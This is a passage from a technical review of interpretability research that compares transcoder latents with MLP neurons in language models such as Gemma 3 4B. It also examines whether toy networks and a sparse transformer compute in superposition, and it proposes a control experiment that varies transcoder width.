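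A neuron feature usually follows its neuron closely but is active less often. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron ranked among the 32 most active neurons. So the feature covers only some of the contexts where the neuron is strongly active.

These figures are compatible with Ye and colleagues' finding that most latents match no neuron. They counted latents, and by that measure 91% of the Gemma 3 4B dictionary also falls outside the neuron features, though those latents produce only 36% of the activations. They also required a similarity of 0.9 and tested a layer halfway through the model. In most models, neuron features become common only in the later layers. Finally, they looked for the highest similarity and ignored strongly negative ones. A latent that perfectly copies a neuron's negative side writes along $-w_{\text{out}}$,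 so their method would not match it to that neuron. The true share of unmatched latents may therefore be well below 66%.

### Replacing the layer with its most active neurons

If strongly active neurons do most of the layer's work, a model that keeps only those neurons should still predict text well. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept between 32 and 128 of the strongest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. In Gemma 3 4B this worked badly by itself, with an FVU above 1. They then trained a linear map to correct the pruned output $y$, using the same map for every token:

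$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b$$

With this correction, the pruned neurons beat the transcoders across the tested models on KL divergence, which measures how far the replacement moves the model's predictions from the original ones. The neurons still had a much higher FVU, so they preserved more of what the predictions depend on despite reproducing the layer's output less accurately. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

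The comparison gives the neurons one advantage, because the training loss for their correction included the KL divergence, while a transcoder normally trains only to match the layer's output. The result shows that a few dozen neurons per layer explain most of the layer's behaviour. It doesn't show that neurons are better than latents, since transcoders with a similar correction might do as well.

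Two other tests gave mixed results. On 113 detection tasks, covering topics such as sentiment and programming code, the best single neuron in every model did at least as well on average as the best single latent. In attribution graphs with the usual 10 to 100 active units per token, however, the public Gemma transcoders explained more of the influence on a prediction than the same number of neurons did. The TopK transcoders trained for the study had no such advantage.

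### Whether the other latents describe the layer

The latents that match no neuron could still be real functions that several neurons compute together. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for signs of this by comparing the transcoder's Jacobian with the layer's. Each active latent adds a term to the transcoder's Jacobian, so they could also compare the neuron features and the other latents separately. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the layer's. The neuron features alone reached the same value, and the other latents alone reached only about 0.05.

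Neuron features have an advantage on this test because the layer's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from neurons. Correct latents can also match poorly if the layer computes in superposition, as in the example with 10,000 neurons, where an AND latent scored 0.2. A copy of one of that layer's 25 active neurons would also score 0.2, so superposition does not always make AND latents score lower than neurons. But if each neuron read 200 bits instead of 50, the AND latent would score 0.1 and the copy would still score 0.2. The gap in Gemma is therefore evidence against the other latents, but it does not rule them out.

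The researchers also measured how far each encoder vector had moved from its random initialization. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 latents, the encoders of neuron features typically had a similarity of about zero with their initial directions, so training had changed their directions completely. The other encoders had a median similarity of 0.48, and many were above 0.8, so their directions come partly from the random initialization. In a JumpReLU transcoder, though, most of the live latents had moved far from their initial directions whether or not they matched a neuron, so the result depends on the training method.

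Many encoders move so little during training that their starting directions matter. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained another TopK transcoder whose encoders all started close to candidate directions, a method they call neuron initialisation. After training, 92% of the encoders had a similarity above 0.5 with a neuron, compared with 11% after an ordinary start. For decoders, which had started at zero, the share was 93%, compared with 12%. With 32 active latents, neuron initialisation gave a worse FVU (0.209, compared with 0.195 without it) but a slightly better KL divergence.

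The same layer can therefore have two dictionaries of equal width and similar fit, one in which most latents resemble neurons and one in which few do. The dictionary with neuron initialisation has about 13 latents for every candidate, similar to the construction that divides a neuron's contexts among several latents. Their width does not show how many functions the layer computes.

### Stable latents at different widths

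Latents that reappear when a transcoder is retrained with a new random seed are better candidates for functions of the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 latents active per token and widths from 32,000 to 1 million. A latent is stable if the other transcoder in the pair has a latent whose encoder and decoder both have a similarity above 0.7 to its own. The last column shows the number of stable latents that are not neuron features.

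| Latents | Stable | Neuron features | Both | Stable, not neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

At most widths, the majority of stable latents (those that reappear in a second training run) are neuron features, and the number of stable latents grows slowly with width. The widest dictionary has about 50 latents for each of the layer's 20,480 candidates, but only 22,000 of its latents are stable, or just over one per candidate.

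The last column counts stable latents that aren't neuron features, which could be evidence for computation in superposition. Their number grows from 2,200 in the narrowest dictionary to 11,500 in the widest, where they make up about half of all stable latents. If layers compute many rare functions, wider dictionaries should find more of them, and the new ones should be rarer. The activations fit this prediction. These latents produce 6.3% of activations in the narrowest dictionary and 3.2% in the widest, so the average one is active on one token in 550 in the narrowest and one in 5,600 in the widest.

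Some of the growth may come only from latents being reclassified. The number of stable neuron features falls by 2,100 when the dictionary grows from 256,000 to 1 million latents. The layer hasn't lost any neurons, and the researchers suspect that competition in wide dictionaries makes latents more specialised and so less similar to their neurons. If those 2,100 latents are still stable but no longer similar enough to count as neuron features, they account for more than half of the 3,700 added to the last column.

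Even if all 11,500 are separate functions and each of the 20,480 candidates (the two signs of each neuron) is a function too, the layer computes only about 32,000 functions, or about three per neuron. That would still be computation in superposition, but on a much smaller scale than a million latents would suggest.

JumpReLU transcoders give a very different count for the same layer. One with 262,000 latents, about 30 of them active per token, had 13,000 neuron features and 67,000 stable latents. At least 54,000 stable latents match no neuron. That is more than five for every neuron in the layer. A TopK transcoder of the same width, trained with the same code, had 28,000 stable latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for the large stable set and leave the question to future work.

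This is the best evidence in their study for functions beyond the neurons, and it means their claim that most stable latents are neuron features applies only to TopK transcoders. But these latents could be stable for other reasons, such as every run picking up fragments or repeated passages from the same text. The researchers also haven't tested whether the latents describe effects the layer actually has.

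### Addition and line breaks

Researchers already knew a good deal about the computation in two cases, one of which is addition in Llama 3.1 8B. *Arithmetic in the Wild* describes 28 neurons, all in layer 18, that make up about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. They fall into clusters that each handle a different period of the sum. Setting all 28 to zero reduces accuracy on addition from about 94% to 24%.

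Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for these neurons in a public transcoder with 131,072 latents for the same layer. They found 87 latents that write mainly into the small subspace that holds the sum. Of these, 63 had decoders that closely matched the addition neurons, and most were active on the same pairs of numbers as their neurons. That is just over two latents per neuron, about as many as expected if each sign of a neuron has its own latent. The transcoder has nine latents per neuron overall, but on this task it mostly recovered the same neurons.

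The other 24 latents matched the neurons less well. Removing them alone had no noticeable effect on accuracy, so the researchers regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. That interpretation is less certain because removing the 63 close matches reduced accuracy only to 75%, while removing all 87 latents reduced it to 31%. The 24 latents therefore have a large effect on accuracy once the others are gone, perhaps because they carry part of the same signal.

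The other case is text wrapped to a fixed width, where a model has to track how far it is from the end of the line. Researchers at Anthropic had found latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are most active at particular positions in the line. Shabalin and Piotrowski wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* to various widths and looked for similar latents in Gemma 3 4B. In layer 20, seven of the eight clearest latents were most active at the same position as a single neuron, and most of the seven were neuron features.

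The eighth latent was less sharply tuned and didn't match any neuron's weights, but its activity over the line resembled that of 462 neurons. It could be a function that many neurons share or a product of training. In a broader search across all layers, the proportion of neuron features was much lower: 27 of the 142 latents with a single peak somewhere in the line. The researchers consider that search too loose because it included latents with broad, indistinct peaks.

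### Where single neurons fall short

The evidence so far mostly concerns strong activations in later layers. Single neurons are less informative for weaker activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten excerpts for each of two units and asked which unit another excerpt belonged to. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder latents when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the full range.

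The weaker activations seem to fall into several themes. The researchers took 50 neurons and sorted each neuron's activations into 16 clusters by which other neurons were active. A language model could tell two clusters apart 93% of the time using excerpts from those clusters. Given only what four related neurons usually respond to, it matched activations to the right cluster 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So a neuron can respond to several different things, and the neurons active alongside it help to show which one is present, as computation in superposition predicts.

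However, separate themes aren't necessarily separate functions. A neuron always writes along the same line, whatever activates it. If it has the same effect in every context, dividing its activity by theme only describes one function in more detail. The themes are separate functions if the neuron combines with other neurons to produce a different effect for each theme.

A case study of the word "red" looks more like such a combination. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate "красное", the Russian word for red. In layer 22, three neurons were active, none of which stands only for red:

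- one responds to "red" and "transparent"
- one responds to various colours
- one responds to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy"

A TopK transcoder had latents that were active only on "red". One of these latents had a decoder vector close to a weighted sum of four neurons' writing directions, with weights of 0.68, 0.38, 0.15 and 0.09. The vector's similarity to this sum was 0.85, compared with 0.73 to the strongest neuron's direction alone.

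Here several neurons with other functions seem to produce a "red" signal together. But this evidence comes from a single prompt, and another transcoder for the same layer contained only latents related to the individual neurons. The TopK transcoder also had a second "red" latent, built from nearly the same neurons and active at the same time, which suggests some splitting. Showing that the layer computes "red" as a separate function would require testing whether the neurons together have an effect that they lack individually.

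Common two-word phrases, or bigrams, are a more systematic exception. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers that could read only a limited number of neurons. Their tests included phrases like "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski extended this to 1,500 phrases in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each phrase, they selected the neuron and the latent that detected it best, then checked whether the text that most strongly activated each one contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the latents and almost none of the neurons.

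Together, the neurons do carry the information. In the first layer, a classifier that read one neuron scored 0.89 on average, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. One that read eight neurons scored 0.99, the same as a single latent. We would expect this if the layer computes phrases in superposition, because each phrase would then activate a small group of neurons, and each of those neurons would also respond to other things. But a random layer can also make such combinations readable, so the classifiers alone don't show that the model uses them.

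The number of phrase latents also depends heavily on how the transcoder is trained. For Qwen 3 4B, a plain TopK transcoder had a matching latent for only 2.6% of the phrases. A version that was also trained to reconstruct the output with smaller parts of its dictionary had one for 21.7%, although both detected the phrases about equally well. The phrases are therefore available in the layer even when they don't have their own latents.

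Mixture-of-experts models have more neurons per layer, split into many separate blocks, and use only a few blocks on each token. One such model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, has about 92,000 neurons per layer. For 20.1% of the phrases, its best neuron responded most strongly to text containing the phrase. Training therefore seems to give some phrases their own neurons when a layer has many. This suggests that ordinary layers share neurons among phrases because they have too few, although the models also differ in other ways.

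Neuron features are also rarer in early layers. At a threshold of 0.7, they produce 22% of the Gemma 3 4B transcoder's activations in the first half of the model and 53% in the second half. For Gemma 3 12B, the shares are 12% and 43%. Two of the 13 transcoders show the opposite trend, including one for Qwen 3 1.7B. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that the general pattern agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' view that early layers compute more in superposition. Early layers are also where models combine the tokens of names and phrases, and where the argument from memorised facts is strongest.

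Another experiment shows that a trained layer can use the same neurons for several functions when it has too few. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained gated layers of various widths to imitate an MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B with 10,240 neurons. An imitation of the same width matched 73% of the original neurons. One with 1,280 neurons matched only 0.9% of them, yet its FVU was just 0.15. The imitation with 2,560 neurons had no counterpart for a neuron that is active on opening brackets, but it produced a similar signal by combining neurons for dashes, commas and digits.

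A match may be missing because the transcoder failed to learn a neuron that matters. Even an imitation with exactly the right architecture failed to copy more than a quarter of the neurons. A network can also reproduce a neuron's effect without having any unit that resembles the neuron. The original layer might likewise compute functions that none of its neurons resembles, but the experiment doesn't show that it does. A small network can also achieve a low FVU by imitating only the most active neurons well, since the neurons' average activity varied by a factor of about 10,000.

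Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure what their results mean for computation in superposition. They doubt that dictionaries can separate functions that share neurons within one layer, but such functions may exist even if dictionaries can't separate them. They also don't know how far the original model represents the latents for phrases and colours. They studied mainly strong activations, and except in the addition case they judged latents by their weights and Jacobians, without switching off the neurons behind them. Switching off neurons could show whether small groups of them produce the 54,000 stable latents that match no neuron, and whether each group has its own effect.

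## Tests on networks whose computation is known

Nobody knows how many functions an MLP layer in a language model computes, so there is no known count to compare with the number of latents. Small networks trained on a known task can provide one. They can also show whether training ever produces computation in superposition, because the theorems prove only that weights capable of it exist.

The computation in Olah's absolute-value layer is known, but the layer has a neuron for every function it computes. Researchers took longer to find a trained network that clearly computes more functions than it has neurons, and the first candidate was misleading.

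### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons on a task that seems to need 100. The network has 100 inputs, most of which are zero at any given time, and the others lie between −1 and 1. For each input $x_i$, the network has to output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$.

A fixed random matrix maps the inputs to a 1,000-dimensional vector, which serves as the residual stream. The MLP layer adds its output to this vector, and the transpose of the same matrix reads out the 100 answers. The vector already encodes every $x_i$, so the layer only has to add the 100 ReLUs.

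Without superposition, the layer could use one neuron for each of 50 functions and ignore the rest. When the input of an ignored function is active, the average squared error is

$$\tfrac12\int_{-1}^{1}\mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2\,dx = \tfrac16$$

The loss of this naive solution, averaged over all 100 functions, is therefore 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network achieved a lower loss, and each of its neurons contributed to several outputs.

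Braun and colleagues built the network to test a method that splits a model's weights into components. The components must add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should be needed on any one input. Given 130 components, the method learned one for each of the 100 functions. The researchers then removed half of the components at random. The output changed a lot if the components for the active inputs were among those removed, but barely changed otherwise. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) decomposed the same kind of network with a more scalable method and also reported recovering its mechanisms.

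Computation in superposition depends on sparse inputs, and Braun and colleagues suspected that their network depended on sparsity less than it should. Their experiments didn't settle whether the network computed in superposition, so they called the phenomenon "compressed computation" instead.

### What the mixing term explains

The doubt was justified. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the task had an unintended part. The 100 random vectors that carry the inputs are only roughly at right angles, with dot products of about 0.03 in either direction. Reading out one input therefore picks up a little of all the others. If the columns of $W_E$ are the 100 vectors, the layer is really training on the target

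$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^{\top}W_E$$

where the second term corrects for the mixing.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain layer on this target and reproduced the original results. When they set $M$ to zero, the layer no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs. When they trained a layer with the mixing term and then continued training without it, its loss went straight back to that of the naive solution. Random matrices worked about as well as the original $M$, and the advantage over the naive solution grew with the size of their entries up to about 0.03, then shrank.

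A rough calculation shows how mixing can lower the loss without superposition. The trained layer's reading weights were mostly non-negative. Suppose none are negative and only one input is active. If that input is positive, every ReLU passes its value on unchanged, so the layer acts as a linear map that responds along at most 50 directions. If the input is negative, the layer outputs zero.

The target is also linear for positive inputs, where it equals $(I+M)x$. Without $M$, all 100 directions matter equally, so a map limited to 50 of them misses half of the target, which again gives a loss of 0.083. With $M$, some directions matter more than others, and the best 50 miss only about a quarter. The loss could then fall to about 0.065, including the error on negative inputs. This estimate is optimistic, because non-negative weights may not be able to use the best 50 directions. But it fits the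 finding that the neurons' directions lay mostly among the 50 that $M$ makes most important.

Bhagat and colleagues also built a layer by hand from a factorisation of $M$ with one non-negative factor. This layer beat the naive solution but not the trained layer, so part of the advantage is still unexplained. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single runs without error bars. Even so, the control with $M$ set to zero is hard to reconcile with the original interpretation, because a layer that could compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons would not need the mixing term to do so.

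The network had seemed to compute in superposition. It beat the obvious baseline, responded to all 100 inputs in much the same way, and shared its neurons among them. Two decomposition methods divided it into the expected parts. A transcoder with a low FVU and 100 live latents would have added little to this evidence. Changing the task to remove the other explanation exposed the problem.

### A shared code

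Removing the mixing term was not enough to produce computation in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim connected 50 neurons directly to the 100 inputs, with no residual path, and trained the network to output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each input. On average, two inputs were active at a time. With the usual squared error, the network learned the naive solution of computing 50 functions almost perfectly and the other 50 not at all.

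They then trained on the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors much more weight. An error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of 0.5 under squared error, but as much as sixteen under the fourth power. Ignoring a function causes large errors, while sharing neurons causes many small ones, so the fourth power favours sharing.

The new network computed all 100 functions about equally well. The standard deviation of the functions' errors, divided by their mean, was between 0.028 and 0.046 for exponents from 2.5 to 8. For the network trained on squared error it was 0.999. The ratio is 1 if half the functions have no error and the others all have the same error.

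Each input has a strong positive weight, about 0.34, to between five and seven neurons and a slightly negative weight to all the others. Each neuron receives strong positive weights from 10 to 12 inputs. The output weights follow nearly the same pattern in reverse, from neurons to outputs, so the network computes each output from the same neurons that the corresponding input activates.

To test this account, the researchers copied the activations that one input produced in its own group of neurons into another input's group. In every pair with groups of equal size, the largest output was then the one for the second input. Which neurons are active therefore identifies the function, and the exact strengths of their activations matter much less.

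They also rebuilt the network from three numbers: one weight for neurons in an input's group, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. The table compares the fourth-power loss of several such networks with the trained network's.

| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained with fourth-power loss | 1 |
| Three numbers, the trained network's groups | 1.13 |
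| Three numbers, designed groups with little overlap | 1.12 |
| Three numbers, random groups | 1.90 |
| 50 functions computed, a constant offset for the rest | about 26 |
| 50 functions computed, the rest ignored | about 28 |
| Random weights | about 56 |

Sharing makes the network's outputs about 19% too small, because weaker outputs also leak less into the outputs for inactive inputs. Even so, its loss is much lower than that of any network that computes only half the functions, and the target has no mixing term that could explain the difference. The researchers got the same solution when they restored the 1,000-dimensional embedding but still left out the residual path.

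The choice of loss matters in other experiments too. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trained 400 small networks and measured how much the best linear readout of one feature picks up from the others. With fourth-power loss, this cross-talk was within 0.02% of the theoretical minimum. With squared error, it was 19 to 32 times the minimum. But random vectors also come within 0.05% of the minimum, so near-minimum cross-talk is no evidence that a network has learned anything. The evidence for the shared code comes from the errors of the individual functions and the transplant test.

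Other trained networks share neurons differently. In *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, Newgas reports that in networks trained to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, every neuron helped to compute every output. The network in Gibson's *neural networks learn bloom filters* has to identify which of its inputs are active. It seems to use binary codes, much like the network with fourth-power loss, although its mechanism is only partly understood. A method that works on small groups of neurons may therefore fail on a network that uses all its neurons to compute every output.

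These results show that gradient training can find computation in superposition, at least in small networks. It doesn't always do so, even when there are twice as many functions as neurons and the inputs are sparse. Language models train on next-token prediction error, which is neither of the two losses, and it is unclear which of them it resembles for a single MLP layer. Shi and colleagues also caution against concluding that computation always needs a different loss from storage.

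### A language model with known units

Toy tasks leave out the structure of real text. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a language model on short children's stories, which have some of this structure. The model has five layers and represents each token with a 256-dimensional vector. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the largest activations stay on for any token. The layer's output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors, which provide an answer to check against.

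The neurons are unusually easy to interpret. One, for example, is active when a character learns a lesson at the end of a story. When a language model used written explanations to predict where 100 random neurons were active, it was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with about the same prediction loss.

The researchers then trained a transcoder and an SAE on the third layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. For every neuron, they found the latent with the most similar direction and averaged the cosine similarities.

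| Measure | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the neurons' writing directions | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| Similarity to the neurons' reading directions | 0.564 | – |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.009 | 0.036 |

The transcoder also outperformed the SAE at other sparsity levels and with two other training methods. The SAE did badly even though the layer's output is exactly the kind of sparse sum that SAEs are designed for. This supports the argument that predicting a layer's output from its input constrains the latents more than reconstructing the output from itself does.

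A transcoder can fit a layer almost perfectly and still recover its units only approximately. This one has the same formula as the layer, the right number of latents and the right number active, and it leaves less than 1% of the output unexplained. A perfect copy would score 1 on both similarities, while the best match among 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.24. Some of the shortfall from 1 may come from rare neurons, since the average neuron is active on only one token in 1,024 and about 3.5% are hardly ever active. The scoring is also generous in one respect, because the best matches for a neuron's reading and writing directions can be two different latents.

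This experiment doesn't test what happens to surplus latents, because Korznikov and colleagues deliberately gave each dictionary the layer's true width so that it could represent the neurons exactly. A transcoder with 65,536 latents might leave most of them unused, or it might divide the 8,192 neurons into many narrower pieces. The number of latents would be a good guide to the number of units only in the first case.

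### Compressing the sparse layer

The second experiment bears more directly on superposition. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse layer. The dense layer had 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many as the sparse layer, and no limit on how many could be active. Its normalised error was 0.078, so it reproduced about 92% of the variance in the sparse layer's output.

Averaging the dense layer's activations over the tokens where a sparse unit was active shows how the dense layer represents that unit. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total for each sparse unit, and about 150 sparse units accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's activity. The four most important units for one dense neuron had nothing obvious in common. They dealt with body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time.

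The figure of 150 adds little to the finding that the groups are small, because if 8,192 units each depend on about 20 of 1,024 neurons, each neuron must contribute to about 160 units on average. The small groups are the useful finding, and they resemble those in the shared code for 100 ReLUs. The weights support the same conclusion. Each dense neuron's reading and writing directions resembled a weighted average of its sparse units' directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled weights.

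The dense layer probably computes in superposition to some extent, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The dispute over compressed computation shows what is missing, including a baseline. If all the sparse units mattered equally and independently, a dense layer that copied 1,024 of them and ignored the rest would miss seven eighths of the variance, far more than 8%. But real units don't matter equally, so a few common ones could account for most of the variance. A linear map might account for much of it too. The errors for individual units would show whether the dense layer also handles the rare ones.

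The mapping between units and neurons is also based only on which ones are active at the same time. Eight sparse units are normally active on each token, so the average for one unit includes dense neurons that respond to the other seven. The researchers found that units which often occur together have more similar groups of dense neurons, and took this as a sign that the dense layer merges those units. Some of that similarity would appear even if the dense layer kept the units separate.

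The count of 8,192 units may overstate how many functions the layer computes, because training for sparsity produced the units and some may be fragments of broader functions. The dense layer could then compute those broader functions with fewer neurons and no superposition. This is unlikely to be the complete explanation, because the units behind a single neuron have unrelated meanings, but that evidence comes from one example.

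The transplant test would help here. Researchers could move the activations of the 20 or so dense neurons linked to one sparse unit into the group linked to another unit, then check whether the output changes to the second unit's known vector. They could also switch a group off and check whether the output loses the linked unit's contribution and little else.

### The missing control

None of these studies varies the width of a transcoder on a layer where the true number of functions is known. A simple test would be to train transcoders of several widths on a layer that shares its neurons among functions and on one that doesn't, then check whether the number of latents distinguishes the two layers. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a test.

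The networks for this test are already available. One was trained with fourth-power loss and the other with squared error. They have the same architecture and data, but only the network trained with fourth-power loss shares its neurons. Two more layers would strengthen the comparison.

| Layer | Neurons | Nonlinear functions | Correct ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth-power loss, shared neurons | 50 | 100 | 2 |
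| Squared error, half the functions ignored | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| One neuron for every function | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Original task with the mixing term | 50 | disputed | probably not above 1 |

The two layers that compute all 100 functions have nearly the same outputs, apart from the interference and weakened answers in the layer with shared neurons, so their transcoders should learn nearly the same latents. No transcoder can detect sharing directly. It can at most give the correct number of functions, and inferring sharing also requires comparing that number with the number of neurons.

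If the latent count is reliable, it should level off near 100 for the layer with shared neurons and near 50 for the layer that ignores half the functions. If it keeps rising with width for both, a surplus of latents isn't evidence of computation in superposition. The original task would be the hardest test, because two other methods have already given misleading results on it. If a transcoder found 100 latents there, the ratio would be 2 for a layer that probably doesn't compute in superposition.

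The widths should go up to 128 latents per neuron, as in the widest Gemma 3 270M transcoder, or 6,400 latents for a layer of 50 neurons. The number of active latents should also vary. With two of 100 inputs active on average, each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs has both inputs positive on about one example in 10,000. A transcoder limited to one active latent could reduce its error with separate latents for such pairs, so the count could far exceed 100 even for the layer that does share its neurons.

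When inputs are independent, little else would cause a transcoder to split functions, so success on such inputs alone would be weak evidence. A second version should therefore change the data but not the layer. For example, the inputs to the squared-error layer could come in 500 recurring combinations. The layer would still compute 50 functions with the same weights, so any increase in the number of latents would have to come from the data. Researchers could repeat this with inputs that always occur together, or with one example that appears many times, as in Olah's experiment.

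The result would also depend on which latents researchers count. Raw width, live latents, effective features and latents that reappear with a new random seed could all give different counts, and the experiment would show which is closest to the true one. For the layer with shared neurons, researchers could also check whether each latent's output comes from the right five to seven neurons.

The *Sparse Transformer* would allow a similar comparison on text. One set of transcoders would imitate the layer with 8,192 sparse units, and another would imitate the dense layer with 1,024 neurons. If the dense layer computes most of the units in superposition, both sets should recover about the same number of units. If it has dropped the rare ones, its transcoders should recover fewer. The results for the sparse layer would show how many units a transcoder can find under the best conditions.

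Existing work covers parts of this. For stored features, *Replication: Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reports tests of sparse dictionaries on artificial data with known features, including comparisons between dictionaries of different sizes. However, these dictionaries reconstruct activations rather than imitate a computation. Olah explicitly left the case of a layer with too few neurons for later.

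On a real model, the width experiments in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* come closest to a test with a known answer. In Gemma 3 4B, the share of neurons with at least one closely matching latent rose from 78% with 32,000 latents to 93% with 256,000, then levelled off. The experiments can check latents against individual neurons, which are known, but not against any functions the neurons compute together.

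Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test interpretability methods on their network, which may soon fill part of the gap. They have found signs of the same kind of solution in a network with 1,000 functions, 500 neurons and a 500-dimensional vector, but have not yet worked out its code. At that size, many functions would overlap in the vector as well as in the neurons, which is closer to what happens in a language model.
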